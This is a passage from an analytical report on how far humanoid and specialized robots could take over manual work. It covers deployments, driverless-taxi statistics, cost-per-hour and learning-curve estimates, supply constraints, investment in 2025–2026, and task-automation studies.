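In the next project at Spartanburg, the newer Figure 03 will take unsorted components from large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order workers need them, according to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. This demands better perception than loading the same three parts, but a new project is weaker evidence of the robots' value than a large order for the old job would have been. BMW has also extended its trials to Germany with a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics, according to The Truth About Cars'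 *BMW Expands Implementation Of Humanoid Robots*.

GXO's agreement with Apptronik for up to 1,000 humanoids is mostly a plan. Robotics & Automation News reports that trials will begin in 2027 and cover picking, packing, sorting and moving cases. Each use has to meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, and the first North American deployment would follow late that year. GXO employs about 150,000 people, so even if each of the 1,000 robots did as much as one worker, together they would do less than 1 per cent of its work.

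Agility has a firmer agreement with AGCO, a maker of farm machinery. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* describes it as a commercial deployment deal that will put Digit on the production floor of a Kansas factory in 2027. Other contracts fund only a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, the security company Asylon has an 18-month contract to try Digit in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base in Georgia. These announcements are evidence that customers are interested, but they don't show how well the robots work.

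Even the completed deployments are weak evidence about manual work in general, because the companies chose both the sites and the tasks. In most of them, a robot picks up a visible, rigid object and puts it down in a known place. None involved routing a cable, threading a nut behind a panel or working in an unfamiliar building. Companies also have more reason to publicize good trials than bad ones, so the published results are probably better than average.

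### Warehouse robots and industrial arms

Amazon has far more robots than all the humanoid projects combined. It announced its millionth in July 2025, 13 years after it bought Kiva Systems. Kiva's low, wheeled machines slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. The robots only have to lift and drive, so they avoid most of the problems humanoids have with hands and balance.

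The robots still need good traffic control. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, a model that learned from millions of hours of warehouse data to predict where robots will get in each other's way. Amazon expected it to make the robots' travel 10 per cent more efficient across more than 300 sites, according to Robotics & Automation News. Across a fleet of a million robots, that gain would be worth far more than any humanoid project so far.

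Amazon still employs about 1.5 million people, many of whom handle the goods that the robots bring. Amazon says its Vulcan robot, which has touch sensors, can pick and stow about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. When the robot meets an item it can't handle, it signals for a person to take over. If the remaining quarter arrives mixed with the rest, Amazon has to keep people nearby or sort the goods beforehand.

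Amazon has also abandoned a robotic system soon after announcing it. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. According to a February 2026 update to that page, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though other projects still use the underlying technology. If a company with Amazon's experience can drop a new machine within four months, a humanoid trial at a less experienced company is even less certain to last.

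Amazon is now using large AI models in its robots too. HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that Amazon had built a model with 62 billion parameters and was running it on 500 robots. That is one in every 2,000 of Amazon's robots. This deployment shows that Amazon is willing to use such a model at work, but not how much the model improves the robots' output. Amazon also has an upgraded mobile robot that can respond to conversational instructions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

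Specialized robots have much longer working records than humanoids. By 2025, Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting robots had operated for over 200,000 hours at customers' sites, about 160 times as long as Figure's humanoids had at BMW. The company judged at the time that the published success rates of general robot models were well below what industry needs. It had a commercial interest in that judgement, and general models have improved a great deal since, but few have a comparable record of paid work.

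A company can also make the work easier by building a new warehouse around its machines, avoiding many of the awkward tasks that a humanoid would face in an old one. In October 2026 the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics hub where more than 90 robots work at three to four times human productivity, according to HumanoidMegaHub. The hub cut 39 jobs, while Aeon's workforce grew by more than 11,000 in the same year.

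Industrial arms show the same advantage. An arm that repeats one weld at a fixed station can beat a person on speed, accuracy and working hours. There are about 5 million industrial arms worldwide, compared with some 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. At BMW, arms welded the parts that humanoids had loaded. The humanoids took over the job of bringing parts from racks to the machine. Many of the manual jobs left in factories are of this kind, so a humanoid could be valuable there even if it never learned to weld.

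### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the most mature example of robots that work by themselves in public. They do only one job, but they do it on ordinary streets, among people who have not been trained to behave around them. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It gave its first driverless ride on public roads in 2015 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
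|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 |

Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025, but the next doubling took about a year and a half, going by the half a million rides that Fortune reported in November. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* had calculated that Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if the earlier pace continued. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February, or roughly one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

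People still help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, similar to the higher estimate for the shelf-stacking robots in Japan. At 400,000 rides a week, each assistant covers an average of 34 rides an hour. That allows less than two minutes per ride, so most rides must need little or no help. The 70 do not include the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

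Remote assistants for autonomous cars answer questions and suggest what to do, while the car's own software controls the steering and brakes. This avoids the delay problem in teleoperation, but it works only if the software can reject bad advice. All seven companies that Senator Ed Markey questioned in 2026 claimed that their software would do so. Markey's office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim, and that the companies have no common limit for delay. Some assistants work overseas, which Markey considers a risk to safety and national security, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

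Waymo estimates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. It puts the reduction in crashes with serious injuries at 55, or 95 per cent, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026).

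Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would normally have only about three in 270 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that the safety data come only from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. The record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate now, but much weaker evidence that they would be safer in other conditions, such as on snowy country roads.

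California's Department of Motor Vehicles also banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, despite their good average record. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, and that the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

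The regulator objected mainly because the problem had come back. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the ban as the second halt to freeway rides in 2026. City rides continued in 15 metropolitan areas, so most of the service kept running. An employer could similarly keep a robot out of one aisle until the maker had corrected a fault.

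Waymo took about five years to go from a ride without a driver to a public service, and six more to reach half a million rides a week. It could buy its cars from existing factories and had only one job to automate. A humanoid's maker also has to develop the body and teach it many tasks. But a warehouse is private and orderly, a dropped box does much less damage than a crash, and an employer can start with one robot on a night shift. Robots could therefore spread faster in some workplaces than driverless taxis have, and much more slowly in homes and streets.

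General AI could shorten the engineering, but some of the evidence on safety has to come from hours of operation. If serious accidents happen at random, it takes about 3 million hours without one to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would reach that total in nine months, while the eight robots in AgiBot's test would need 94 years at the same pace.

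## Cost per hour, production capacity and investment

Once an employer knows how much a robot gets done, it can calculate what an hour's worth of human work costs and compare that with a wage:

c = (P/L + m + e + k + u) / R

where P is the purchase price, L is the working life in scheduled hours, and m, e, k and u are the hourly costs of maintenance, energy, computing and supervision. R is output relative to a person's, after all the losses described earlier.

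### A current robot and a mass-produced one

UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590.3 million yuan, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). That is about $96,000 each, including services, so $100,000 is a reasonable estimate of the price of a current robot. Suppose such a robot works 4,000 hours a year for three years and performs like the box-moving robot in the previous section, producing half as much as a person and needing 8.5 minutes of help per hour.

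The mass-produced robot in the table costs $20,000, Tesla's reported target for its Optimus humanoid. It works 5,000 hours a year for four years, and one person supervises 50 such robots. Maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year in both cases.

| Cost per scheduled hour | Current robot | Mass-produced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $8.33 | $1.00 |
| Maintenance | $8.33 | $1.33 |
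| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Computing | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Supervision, at $30 an hour | $4.25 | $0.60 |
| Total | $22.01 | $3.53 |
| Output relative to a person | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cost of an hour's worth of human work | $44 | $4.40 |

The current robot costs $44 for an hour's worth of work, so it can't compete with a worker who costs $30 an hour. Halving its price and maintenance costs would reduce the $44 to $27. Doubling its output instead would reduce it to $22. Even if the body were free and never broke, the computing and the helper would still cost almost $11 for an hour's worth of work.

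The computing figures assume a specialized model on a shared server. A general language model that controlled every movement would cost far more. According to Playground's figures from autumn 2026, three minutes of such control costs about $12, or $240 an hour. At that price, making the body cheaper would hardly reduce the total cost per hour.

Benjie Holson, who devised the Humanoid Olympic Games, published a similar calculation in the newsletter General Robots. A $60,000 robot that lasts three years costs $20,000 a year. Two repairs a year add $4,000, including lost revenue, and remote and on-site supervision add $2,000. The robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour for six eight-hour shifts a week, or about $75,000 a year. At first, it therefore seems to save $49,000 a year.

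Holson then corrects for idle time and speed. Jobs consist of many small tasks, so a robot that can do only some of them stands idle for at least 15 per cent of the time. The robot also takes about three times as long as a person to do a task. Its work is then worth only $21,000 a year, $5,000 less than the robot costs. With these figures, it breaks even only if it takes less than about 2.5 times as long as a person.

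Holson considered a production cost of $30,000 nearly impossible, but Unitree now lists its H2 humanoid at $29,900 before tax and shipping. At that price, Holson's slow robot would make about $5,000 a year instead of losing it. But the list price doesn't prove that the H2 can do the job or last for three years.

### The 2023 estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made an early full estimate of the robots that general AI would need. They asked whether AI would do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost by 2043, with a ceiling of $25 an hour. They argued that without robots, AI at that price would change fairly little, because about 90 per cent of workers earn less and few jobs are purely electronic.

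They allowed $15 of the $25 for computing and $10 for the robot's body. To estimate how long a body might last, they looked at other machines. Long-haul trucks last about 12,000 hours, tractors 4,000 to 10,000, and computer-controlled milling machines about 30,000 before most of their parts need replacing. They settled on 20,000 hours, so the robot could cost

$10 × 20,000 = $200,000

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then supposed that AI did a tenth of the world's work, equal to 500 million people working 2,000 hours a year, and that 80 per cent of it required robots. That is 800 billion hours of robot work a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 hours, factories have to build 40 million a year to maintain that amount of work. They gave this step a 60 per cent chance by 2043, provided that the earlier steps, including sufficiently cheap AI, had succeeded.

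The $200,000 figure is too high, because it leaves out maintenance and is based on a robot that works as fast as a person. If a robot does half as much work as a person, and maintaining it over its life costs as much as buying it, its purchase price can be at most $50,000.

Prices have fallen far more than the estimate required. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed from the $75,000 price of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot that an Atlas might cost about $200,000. A $30,000 Unitree robot would have to last only 3,000 hours for its purchase price to work out to $10 an hour.

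Production has also grown. Boston Dynamics was then assembling its robots by hand and had sold only hundreds of Spots. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year. Forty million is still about 600 times as many, or a little over nine doublings.

The evidence on how long robots last has improved least. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Elon Musk listed keeping Optimus from wearing out after a month of use among the problems still to solve. If a $20,000 robot worked around the clock and lasted only a month, or about 730 hours, its body would cost $27 an hour, more than the whole budget in the 2023 estimate.

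### Testing the six-week payback

In Binder's much more optimistic example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces labor costing $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is correct, since six weeks is about 1,000 hours, and 1,000 hours at $30 come to $30,000. But about four full-time workers would be needed to cover those hours. If the job takes only 40 hours a week, payback takes 25 weeks, even with a perfect robot.

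The table adds the losses one at a time. Running costs are $6.50 an hour. This includes maintenance, which costs a third of the robot's price per year of continuous work, and the same electricity, computing and supervision costs as for the current robot above.

| Assumption | Net saving per hour | Payback, around the clock | Payback, 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human output, no running costs | $30.00 | 6 weeks | 25 weeks |
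| Half of human output, no running costs | $15.00 | 12 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Half of human output, with running costs | $8.50 | 21 weeks | 88 weeks |
| Holson's slow robot, with running costs | $2.00 | 89 weeks | 7 years |

Many companies would buy a machine that paid for itself in 21 weeks, so Binder's conclusion holds even after a large cut in output where work continues day and night. It doesn't hold with Holson's figures, because the robot would probably wear out before paying for itself, and small further losses would eliminate the saving.

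Setting up the robot can also cost more than buying it. If engineering the workstation cost $60,000, the payback period in the third row would rise from 21 weeks to 63.

The result depends heavily on the $30,000 price. Edwards (2026) reports in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* that one leading developer puts the cost of its humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. At the same rate, maintenance would cost over $11 an hour for a $300,000 robot, which would never pay for itself if it produced half as much as a human worker.

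Edwards argues that cost, not AI, is now the main barrier to using humanoids in factories. A company that can keep an expensive humanoid busy around the clock could usually buy a specialized machine instead. In parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour, compared with 1,300 to almost 3,000 for specialized robots. Edwards has a commercial interest in this comparison as a cofounder of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems.

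Cost and AI are also harder to separate than Edwards suggests. The formula divides every cost by the robot's output relative to a person's, which depends largely on how well the robot is controlled. An AI that worked faster and made fewer mistakes would lower the same robot body's cost per unit of work.

### Todd's scaling estimate

Mass production could reduce the cost of the body itself. Engineers often describe this with a learning curve, the regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. If cost falls by a fraction r with each doubling, then after d doublings it is

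C = C₀(1 − r)^d

where C₀ is the starting cost. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts with a $100,000 humanoid and production of about 10,000 a year. He assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase to 10 million a year is ten doublings, which would bring the cost to about $10,000.

The choice of 20 per cent matters a great deal. Todd gives a range of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries.

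| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 |
| 10% | $35,000 |
| 20% | $11,000 |
| 40% | $600 |

Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall much further, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car. That suggests $1,000, which he doubles to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make.

A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, and a $2,000 one about 8 cents. Maintenance would roughly double these figures, and electricity would add 3 cents. Todd estimates that computing would initially cost up to $10 an hour, but expects this to become negligible within six years if AI models become three times as efficient every year. The total would then be under $1 an hour, and possibly under 20 cents. Even if the robot did only half as much per hour as a person, the equivalent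 of an hour of human work would cost less than $2.

Todd estimates how fast robot production could grow by comparing robots with cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms, enough for 1.7 billion robots of 80 kilograms. He assumes that half of this capacity could be converted, perhaps in under five years, to make roughly a billion robots a year. As a precedent, he cites car companies that switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

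Without the car factories, growth would take much longer. If production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times as fast as past expansions, partly because the first robots could help build the next factories.

Todd presents these as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the comparison by weight is the weakest of them. Car factories are very efficient at handling the sheet steel, glass, rubber and plastic that make up much of a car's weight, but much of a humanoid's cost is in dozens of small motors, gearboxes and sensors. A car plant could assemble robots but couldn't easily make their joints.

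### Precision parts and Chinese suppliers

Building humanoids in large numbers would require far more precision gearboxes than industrial arms use today. Factories install about 600,000 industrial arms a year. If each has six joints, they need about 3.6 million precision gearboxes. A humanoid with 30 joints in its body needs 30, so the same supply would be enough for only 120,000 humanoids a year. Many humanoids use simpler planetary gears, which more companies can make, but these usually have more play between the teeth, so they position the hands less precisely.

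Some humanoids, including Optimus, also use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push strong enough to bend a knee. Their threads have to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. Manufacturers usually grind them on machines that are expensive, slow to build and in limited supply.

Shortages of raw materials, as well as machinery, could limit the supply of magnets. Compact motors need strong magnets made with the rare-earth metal neodymium, and China makes about 90 per cent of these magnets. If each humanoid needed 3 kilograms, building 40 million a year would take 120,000 tonnes, around half of current annual world production. A billion humanoids would take about twelve times current annual production. Motors without rare earths exist, but they are generally heavier for the same torque.

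The cost of replacing hands alone could push a robot above Todd's estimate of its hourly cost. Suppose a hand lasts 400,000 grasps, in the middle of the range in Pei's survey, and makes 500 an hour. It would wear out in 800 hours. At $930, the price of one of the cheapest models, the hand would cost $1.16 an hour, more than Todd's total for the whole robot. At $5,000, it would cost more than $6 an hour. A robot that costs under $1 an hour would therefore need hands that last many times longer, or a simple gripper.

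Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said that output would depend on the weakest link in the supply chain (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla engineers named the hand as one of the hardest parts and said that custom gears were still a reliability concern. Suppliers have also had trouble keeping up quality at higher volumes (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*).

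China has an advantage because many of the suppliers are already there. Unitree makes its own motors, gearboxes and sensors (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. By Todd's learning curve, production would have to double between four and five times to bring the higher cost down to the lower one.

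This dependence became riskier in November 2026, when China announced that from 29 December companies would need a licence to export certain items for legged robots. In its official statement, the commerce ministry says the items also have military uses, such as reconnaissance, and that it will approve applications that meet its requirements (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). The rules cover complete robots only above a weight of 65 to 80 kilograms, so small models are exempt (Modern Robotics, *China to require export licences for big legged robots*, 2026).

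Foreign robot makers have more reason to worry about the export controls on parts. The rules also cover integrated joints, dexterous hands and related software, as AIAIAI.FYI's *China requires export licenses for legged robots, robot hands and joints* (2026) explains. Chinese manufacturers could suffer too. Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell. The United States has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds, according to Edwards. If the two countries have to build separate supply chains, each will gain production experience, and so cut costs, more slowly.

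A general AI could help solve some of these problems by designing joints that need fewer precision parts or finding faster ways to make them. Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years of general AI. But he points out that the machine tools needed to make robots are in short supply, so investors would bid up their price, and someone would have to build more of them first.

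### What manufacturers ship now

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues accounted for most of the growth. Third-quarter shipments were about 45 per cent above the quarterly average for the first half of the year.

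The five largest manufacturers are all Chinese and shipped 85 per cent of the robots. AgiBot had 28.8 per cent, Unitree 26.1 per cent and UBTech 19.8 per cent. According to HumanoidMegaHub, AgiBot's share had been 43 per cent in the first half. UBTech's deliveries grew fast enough to move it up to third place. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

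Few of these robots do the manual work that a general AI would have to take over. Counterpoint Research (2026) breaks down the about 22,000 robots that manufacturers shipped in the first half of the year.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and data production | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
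| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, compared with roughly 300,000 industrial arms in a typical half-year. Robots used for data production mostly repeat tasks so that developers can train AI models on the recordings. They may be a good investment, but demand for them will last only as long as developers expect the recordings to lead to better robots.

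Other counts differ widely. For the same half-year, one research firm counted 19,100 humanoids and an industry alliance in China counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Analysts don't all count the same machines as humanoids, and many rely on manufacturers' own figures.

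The surveys disagree even more about what the robots are used for. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of the 19,100 robots. This seems to contradict Counterpoint, but a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers could count as commercial in one survey and as entertainment in the other.

Forecasts for 2030 are closer together. IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000 shipments that year, and Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China alone, excluding prototypes and robots that companies keep for themselves (Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026)). Half a million robots that each lasted 20,000 hours would provide 10 billion hours of work, a little over 1 per cent of the 800 billion in the 2023 estimate. But these forecasts are for an ordinary market, and general AI could raise demand enormously.

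### Announced and delivered volumes

Manufacturers have met some of their plans and missed others. The table's 2026 delivery figures for the three Chinese companies combine Counterpoint's first-half data with its third-quarter market shares.

| Company | Announced | Delivered or built |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | About 5,000 in 2025; later a line for 1 million a year | Just under 800 in 2025; several hundred a week by August 2026 |
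| Unitree | Up to 20,000 in 2026 | About 11,200 in nine months |
| AgiBot | Revenue of over 10 billion yuan by 2027 | Nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026; about 14,300 robots in nine months |
| UBTech | 2,000–3,000 Walker S robots in 2026, later raised to 5,000 | About 4,100 humanoids of all types in nine months |
| Hyundai | Capacity for 30,000 robots a year by 2028 | Fewer than about 800 in the third quarter of 2026 |

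Tesla missed its target for 2025 by the widest margin. The 2025 figure is Tesla's share of the 16,000 installations counted in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Most of its 2026 robots stay at Tesla for testing, training and data collection, and those in its factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas. They aren't the version Tesla plans to sell.

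Tesla has installed most of the production line for a million Optimus robots a year at its plant in Fremont, California, but Musk expects the line to need at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week. At 500 a week, it would be running at 2.5 per cent of capacity. Deliveries to other companies should begin around the end of 2027. Tesla also plans to make 10 million a year in Texas in the long term, although its third-quarter results left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

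The Chinese companies have come much closer to meeting their plans, and UBTech raised its target during the year. They also set themselves an easier task. Unitree mostly sells small robots to researchers, schools and entertainers, who don't need them to match a worker's output. Its robots sold for an average of about 166,400 yuan ($25,000) in 2025.

Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, is harder to judge because its large factory isn't due until 2028. The upper limit in the table follows from Counterpoint's ranking, in which the fifth-largest manufacturer, Galbot, shipped about 800 robots in the quarter. The same reasoning doesn't work for Tesla because Counterpoint's count probably leaves out most of the robots it builds for its own use.

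### Investment in 2025 and 2026

Investors are paying for far more capacity than current sales justify. In September 2025 Figure announced more than $1 billion in funding at a valuation of $39 billion. Physical Intelligence, which makes no robots, raised $600 million two months later, and Apptronik raised $520 million in February 2026. Lichtenberg put total 2026 funding for humanoids at nearly $12 billion before the year was over.

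The Chinese government is also a large investor. In March 2025 it announced a state-backed venture fund that aims to attract about 1 trillion yuan (some $140 billion at the time) over 20 years for fields such as AI and robotics. By November, the state planning agency was warning of a possible bubble. It counted more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, many with very similar products, and feared that they would crowd out real research.

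Investment continued for another half-year before it slowed. Monthly investment in the Chinese sector peaked at 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 and fell to 8.7 billion in October, according to figures from the business magazine Caixin quoted in Modern Robotics. Large deals continued. HumanoidMegaHub lists a $400 million round for Digua Robotics on 30 November and the $500 million purchase of RealSense, which makes depth cameras, two days later.

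Unitree's share price since its Shanghai listing on 19 August shows how uncertain investors are about what robot makers are worth. The company sold shares at 150.80 yuan, and they reached 1,100 yuan on the first day, fell to 405 by mid-October and stood at 746 on 1 December. The business changed much less over those months. Unitree's revenue for the first nine months rose by 56 per cent to 1.8 billion yuan, and it made a profit of 387 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

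No other humanoid manufacturer had followed Unitree onto the stock market by early December, though UBTech was already listed. Leju suspended its listing application in September, and Fine Motion withdrew its own. The analytics firm GGII expects at least 15 per cent of Chinese humanoid makers to fail or be bought within three years. That would be normal for a young industry with more than 140 manufacturers, and other companies could still take over the factories and hire the engineers of those that fail.

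Money can speed up the collection of training data. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. If 20,000 robots each practised for 14 hours a day, they would record 280,000 hours daily, more than Generalist had collected in total by November 2025. Many of their hands would also wear out, which would give Tesla the durability data that the industry lacks.

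Investment can also relieve shortages of parts if it reaches the suppliers. The German company Schaeffler, which makes bearings and other precision parts for cars, is putting €400 million into humanoids while cutting 3,460 jobs, according to HumanoidMegaHub. A supplier like this already has grinding machines and people who know how to use them, so it can switch to making robot joints more easily than a car assembly plant can.

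But some steps don't get much faster with more money. A gearbox that has to last five years needs long tests, though engineers can shorten them by increasing the load. A high valuation also doesn't prove that a robot will do useful work, because investors may pay for a small chance of an enormous market. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless-taxi company, Cruise, and stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo also spent billions for years with little revenue, but it now gives half a million rides a week.

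## Which manual jobs could be automated, and what the remainder would hold back

Investors in robots are betting that machines can take over a large share of manual work. Estimates of that share vary widely, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as possible.

### How feasibility studies work

Most studies start from O\*NET, a US database that lists about 19,000 tasks across some 900 occupations. An electrician's tasks, for example, include connecting wires to circuit breakers and testing electrical systems. Researchers rate each task, estimate how much of the job's time it takes, and add up the results:

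A = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + h₃a₃ + …

where h is the share of working hours spent on a task, and a is 1 if a robot can do the task and 0 if it can't. To get a figure for the whole economy, they average A over all occupations and give more weight to those that employ more people.

Each step involves judgement. O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so researchers have to assume a duration. An electrician who tests circuits every day might spend five minutes or five hours on it. The rating also depends on the setting, because a robot that can drive screws on an assembly line may be useless in an attic.

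Many researchers now use language models to do the rating, so the choice of model matters. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions, and one model's average score was 3.6 times another's. The scores measured exposure to language models, but rating what robots can do requires similar judgement.

A robot that can do a task may still cost too much to use. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already do about three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that a further 20 per cent fall in robot prices would make them cost-competitive for just 0.8 per cent of working hours.

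A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as a human worker, according to 최. If the robot did only the welding, the employer would still need someone on site for the rest, and would save on wages only if one worker could cover several robots.

### How much of the work needs a body

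In a 2026 analysis of tasks, Binder asked what work would remain in an economy devoted to building more machines. Such an economy needs mines, power plants, factories and construction sites, but hardly any consumer goods or services, so the analysis leaves out waiters, babysitters and most doctors. Binder used US industry data to find the occupations this economy would need, then sorted their tasks by what a machine would need in order to do them.

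| What the work requires | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| No body, or no longer needed | About 53% |
| Operating a vehicle or machine, such as a crane | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading a gauge or measuring a part | 8% |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% |
| – in factories | About 17% |
| – in the field, such as on construction sites | About 11% |
| – in maintenance and repair | About 6% |

A general AI could do most of the work in the first row from a data centre, since that work is largely routine record-keeping and coordination. Sensors and remote controls would let it read most instruments and operate existing machines. The remaining third of the work needs robots that can move and handle things. Half of that third is in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Maintenance and repair make up 18 per cent of the third, but they are the hardest part to automate because each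 breakdown is different and the equipment is often hard to reach.

Binder guesses that a few per cent of the work would be beyond even a general AI using today's machines, but did not rate each manual task to reach this estimate. For construction, Binder says that a rigorous study would rate each task, and argues instead that the work is coarse and heavy enough for machines. The categories also separate tasks that one person often does together. For example, a worker who reads a gauge and then turns a valve is still needed to turn the valve after a sensor takes over the reading.

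Studies of all jobs include the shops, hospitals and homes that Binder's economy leaves out. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, McKinsey Global Institute, 2025) estimates that existing technology, including systems shown only in laboratories, could in theory automate 57 per cent of US working hours. Software could do 44 per cent of all hours and robots only 13 per cent. Physical work takes up 35 per cent of all hours, so robots could do just over a third of it.

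Ten months after McKinsey, Anthropic put the figure at about three quarters. Progress in robotics probably explains little of the difference. The same study finds that each year over the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the McKinsey figure would rise by only about one percentage point in ten months.

The definitions matter more. Yee and colleagues compared technology with the level of human skill that each task requires. Anthropic's figure includes tasks that robots can do on an unpredictable road, in an orderly warehouse or only on a line built for them. Anthropic also classes 46 per cent of working hours as physical, compared with McKinsey's 35 per cent.

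Another method ignores individual tasks and looks at the abilities a job requires. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and planning a route, and had a language model rate how closely each relates to 52 human abilities, such as finger dexterity. A job's exposure is the weighted average

E = Σ R·w / Σ w

where R is an ability's total score across the 16 capabilities and w reflects how important the ability is in the job and how much of it the job demands. Construction came out as the most exposed group of occupations, followed by farming, transport and production.

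This is an upper limit on what robots might affect if they become good enough, regardless of cost. The 20 most exposed occupations include hand sewers, even though cloth is one of the hardest materials for a robot to handle. The method also can't represent tasks that need several capabilities at once. Removing touch sensing from the list of capabilities changed the ranking less than removing any other, but working on a hidden connector still requires touch, grasping and planning together.

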